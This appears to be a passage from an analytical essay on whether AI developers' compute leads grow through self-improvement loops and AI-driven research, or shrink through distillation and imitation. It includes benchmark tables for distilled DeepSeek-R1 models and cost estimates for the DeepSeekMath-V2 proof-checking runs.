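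The loop could also make a lead grow. A developer with ten times as many chips can generate ten times as many checked answers or attempt harder problems. Suppose each round helps the leader as much as doubling its training compute would, but helps its rival only as much as a 1.5-fold increase. The leader's advantage is then about fourfold after five rounds and 18-fold after ten. The lead keeps growing this way only if every round continues to help. If language models reach a plateau as AlphaGo Zero did, a rival with fewer chips can reach the same plateau later.

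Evidence that developers run such a loop on a large scale is mixed. Ord cites reports that OpenAI trained o3 on the output of many runs of o1. DeepSeek openly ran one round when it built R1. It had an intermediate model write several answers to each question, kept the correct ones and trained on them. But xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training, without a large improvement in performance. Ord wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen a company make the repeated loop work for language models. Training might stop helping after a few rounds, or each round might need a larger model or take too long.

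Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for the loop are in place, because models have become smaller for their training compute and much cheaper to run, which lowers the cost of generating good training data. He adds that it's impossible to tell from public data whether companies run the loop. Developers would build small, cheap models anyway to serve their customers, so the trend is only weak evidence that they run it.

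A clearer case is DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model that writes and checks mathematical proofs, which DeepSeek released in November 2025. Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a checker to score proofs and used the scores to reward a model for writing better ones. As the proofs improved, their mistakes became harder to find, so the team ran the checker many times on each new proof and used the combined verdicts to train a better checker. In the last two rounds, these verdicts replaced human graders entirely. The loop thus worked for a language model, at a company with far less compute than OpenAI. It has not yet been shown to work as well in fields where logical proof can't settle who is right.

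### Spending inference on research

Developers also use their models for AI research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company is handing a growing share of AI development to its own systems, though no system can yet design its successor alone. In one week of July 2026, AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month.

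A simple formula shows how this might make a lead grow faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes it from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour can come from people or AI agents, and compute runs the experiments that test their ideas. With ten times the compute and the same labour, progress is 2.8 times as fast. If the developer also runs agents on its chips, and so has ten times the labour, progress is ten times as fast.

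A small company can rent the same agents, but it gains less from them without chips for experiments. If agents quadruple its labour, it would progress about 2.1 times as fast as before, according to the formula. A rival that also quadruples its research compute would progress four times as fast as before.

METR and Tadepalli disagree about how much of this has already happened. METR estimated that AI accounts for 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the share is below half because much of the acceleration came from additional compute for experiments, which a company has good reason to buy when its researchers become more productive. On this view, the chips that smaller developers lack matter more than the agents.

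Anthropic's S-1, the document it filed before selling shares to the public, suggests that the company takes the idea seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic has an interest in presenting the plan this way because it is asking investors to fund hundreds of billions of dollars of compute, but it would also be taking a risk by spending that much on something it didn't believe in.

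### What rivals can copy

The same kind of training helps rivals to catch up. Once a developer has trained a model to give good answers cheaply, another company can buy those answers and train its own model on them. This is distillation. These are the scores, in per cent, of DeepSeek-R1 and of smaller Qwen2.5 models trained on its outputs, as Epoch AI gives them:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
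|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Even the 7-billion-parameter model scores within five points of R1 on MATH, a set of competition problems that strong models solve easily, but it scores 22 points below R1 on the science questions in GPQA. The smallest model does little better on GPQA than guessing, which scores 25%. A small model can copy a way of reasoning more easily than it can store a large body of knowledge.

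The second column understates R1's size. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token, while the distilled models use all of theirs. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model therefore needs almost as much computation per token as R1 but only about a twentieth of the memory.

Copying a leading model costs very little compared with building one. According to Epoch AI, distilling R1 took around 4 billion tokens, which would cost $160,000 at Fable 5.2's output price. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens. Even if all of these were output tokens, they would cost $4 million at the same price, less than Anthropic spent on compute in an average hour of the third quarter.

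The compute saved by distillation varies a lot between tests. Epoch AI found that matching the distilled models without distillation would take several times as much pre-training compute on GPQA and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. The evidence is weaker for a wider range of abilities. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of several changes. People who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini preferred GPT-5 only 56% of the time, though the mini version does clearly worse on some tests, especially tests of factual recall.

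Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it. For example, if distillation makes a rival's compute three times as effective, the gap shrinks from tenfold to about 3.3-fold. The rival still has to do its own reinforcement learning to make its model reason well on many kinds of task. It also can't use distillation to overtake the model it copies.

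These ratios imply rough delays. Gundlach and colleagues assume the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, so a tenfold gap is worth about ten months and a 3.3-fold gap about five and a half. The measured delays are similar. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October, by Epoch AI's measure. The agreement may be a coincidence, since some open-weight developers have plenty of compute and the 14-fold rate comes partly from old data.

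Rivals also imitate each other's advances, as they did after o1. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, seven months after its release. But Epoch AI points out that large companies also read their rivals' papers and hire away their researchers. A company that learned every secret of a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own.

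### Models that are not for sale

A developer can stop distillation by not selling the model. Rivals could not train on the answers of the model that produced OpenAI's October mathematics results while OpenAI kept it in-house. Anthropic sells the advanced cyber abilities of Mythos 5.2 only to selected customers, which similarly keeps everyone else from training on those answers. The delays of four to seven months are measured between models that outsiders can test, so they leave out any time a developer spent using a model in-house first.

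Even a short period of private use can have lasting results. Whoever first proves a famous theorem gets the credit, and the first company to find a useful drug can patent it. A rival that gets an equally good model four months later can't get that credit or patent.

Keeping a model off the market for long is expensive. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter, up from 48%, according to Dina. The company therefore needs sales from its strongest models to pay for the next ones. A developer with another source of income, such as Google's advertising, could afford to wait longer.

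Ord warns that a company could make its internal models much more capable without anyone else knowing. The EU AI Act's compute threshold might not reveal this, because it brings oversight only once a developer puts the model on the European market.

Even the most expensive subscriptions to publicly available models cost little compared with a salary. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pro in December 2024 at $200 a month. Google's AI Ultra followed at about $250 in May 2025 and xAI's SuperGrok Heavy at $300 in July. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on Pro because people used it more than expected, so some subscribers were getting more inference than they paid for.

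A customer who wants more can pay by the token. At Fable 5.2's price, $300 buys 7.5 million output tokens, and developers sell far larger amounts to companies. But developers also limit how many tokens each customer can use per minute, usually with higher limits for those who spend more. If the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem each wrote 50 tokens a second, together they wrote 30 million tokens a minute. Few customers could get that much capacity at short notice, even if they could pay for it, whereas OpenAI could take it from its other work.

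### A free model with a large bill

DeepSeekMath-V2 shows how far an open-weight model can close this kind of gap. In July 2025, unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Four months later, DeepSeekMath-V2, which anyone could download, also solved five. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very hard contest for university students, where the best human score was 90.

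The model's best results took a great deal of inference. For each problem, it wrote 64 proofs and checked each of them 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks. If no proof passed every check, it took the 64 best, paired each with eight of the criticisms and wrote 512 revised proofs. It could repeat this up to 16 times.

Suppose a check takes 10,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $1. The first round of checks then costs about $41. If the model checks the revised proofs just as thoroughly, each further round costs about $330, and a problem that needs all 16 costs more than $5,000. A university could pay that for one problem it cared about, but trying all of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave its model in October could cost the university $20 million.
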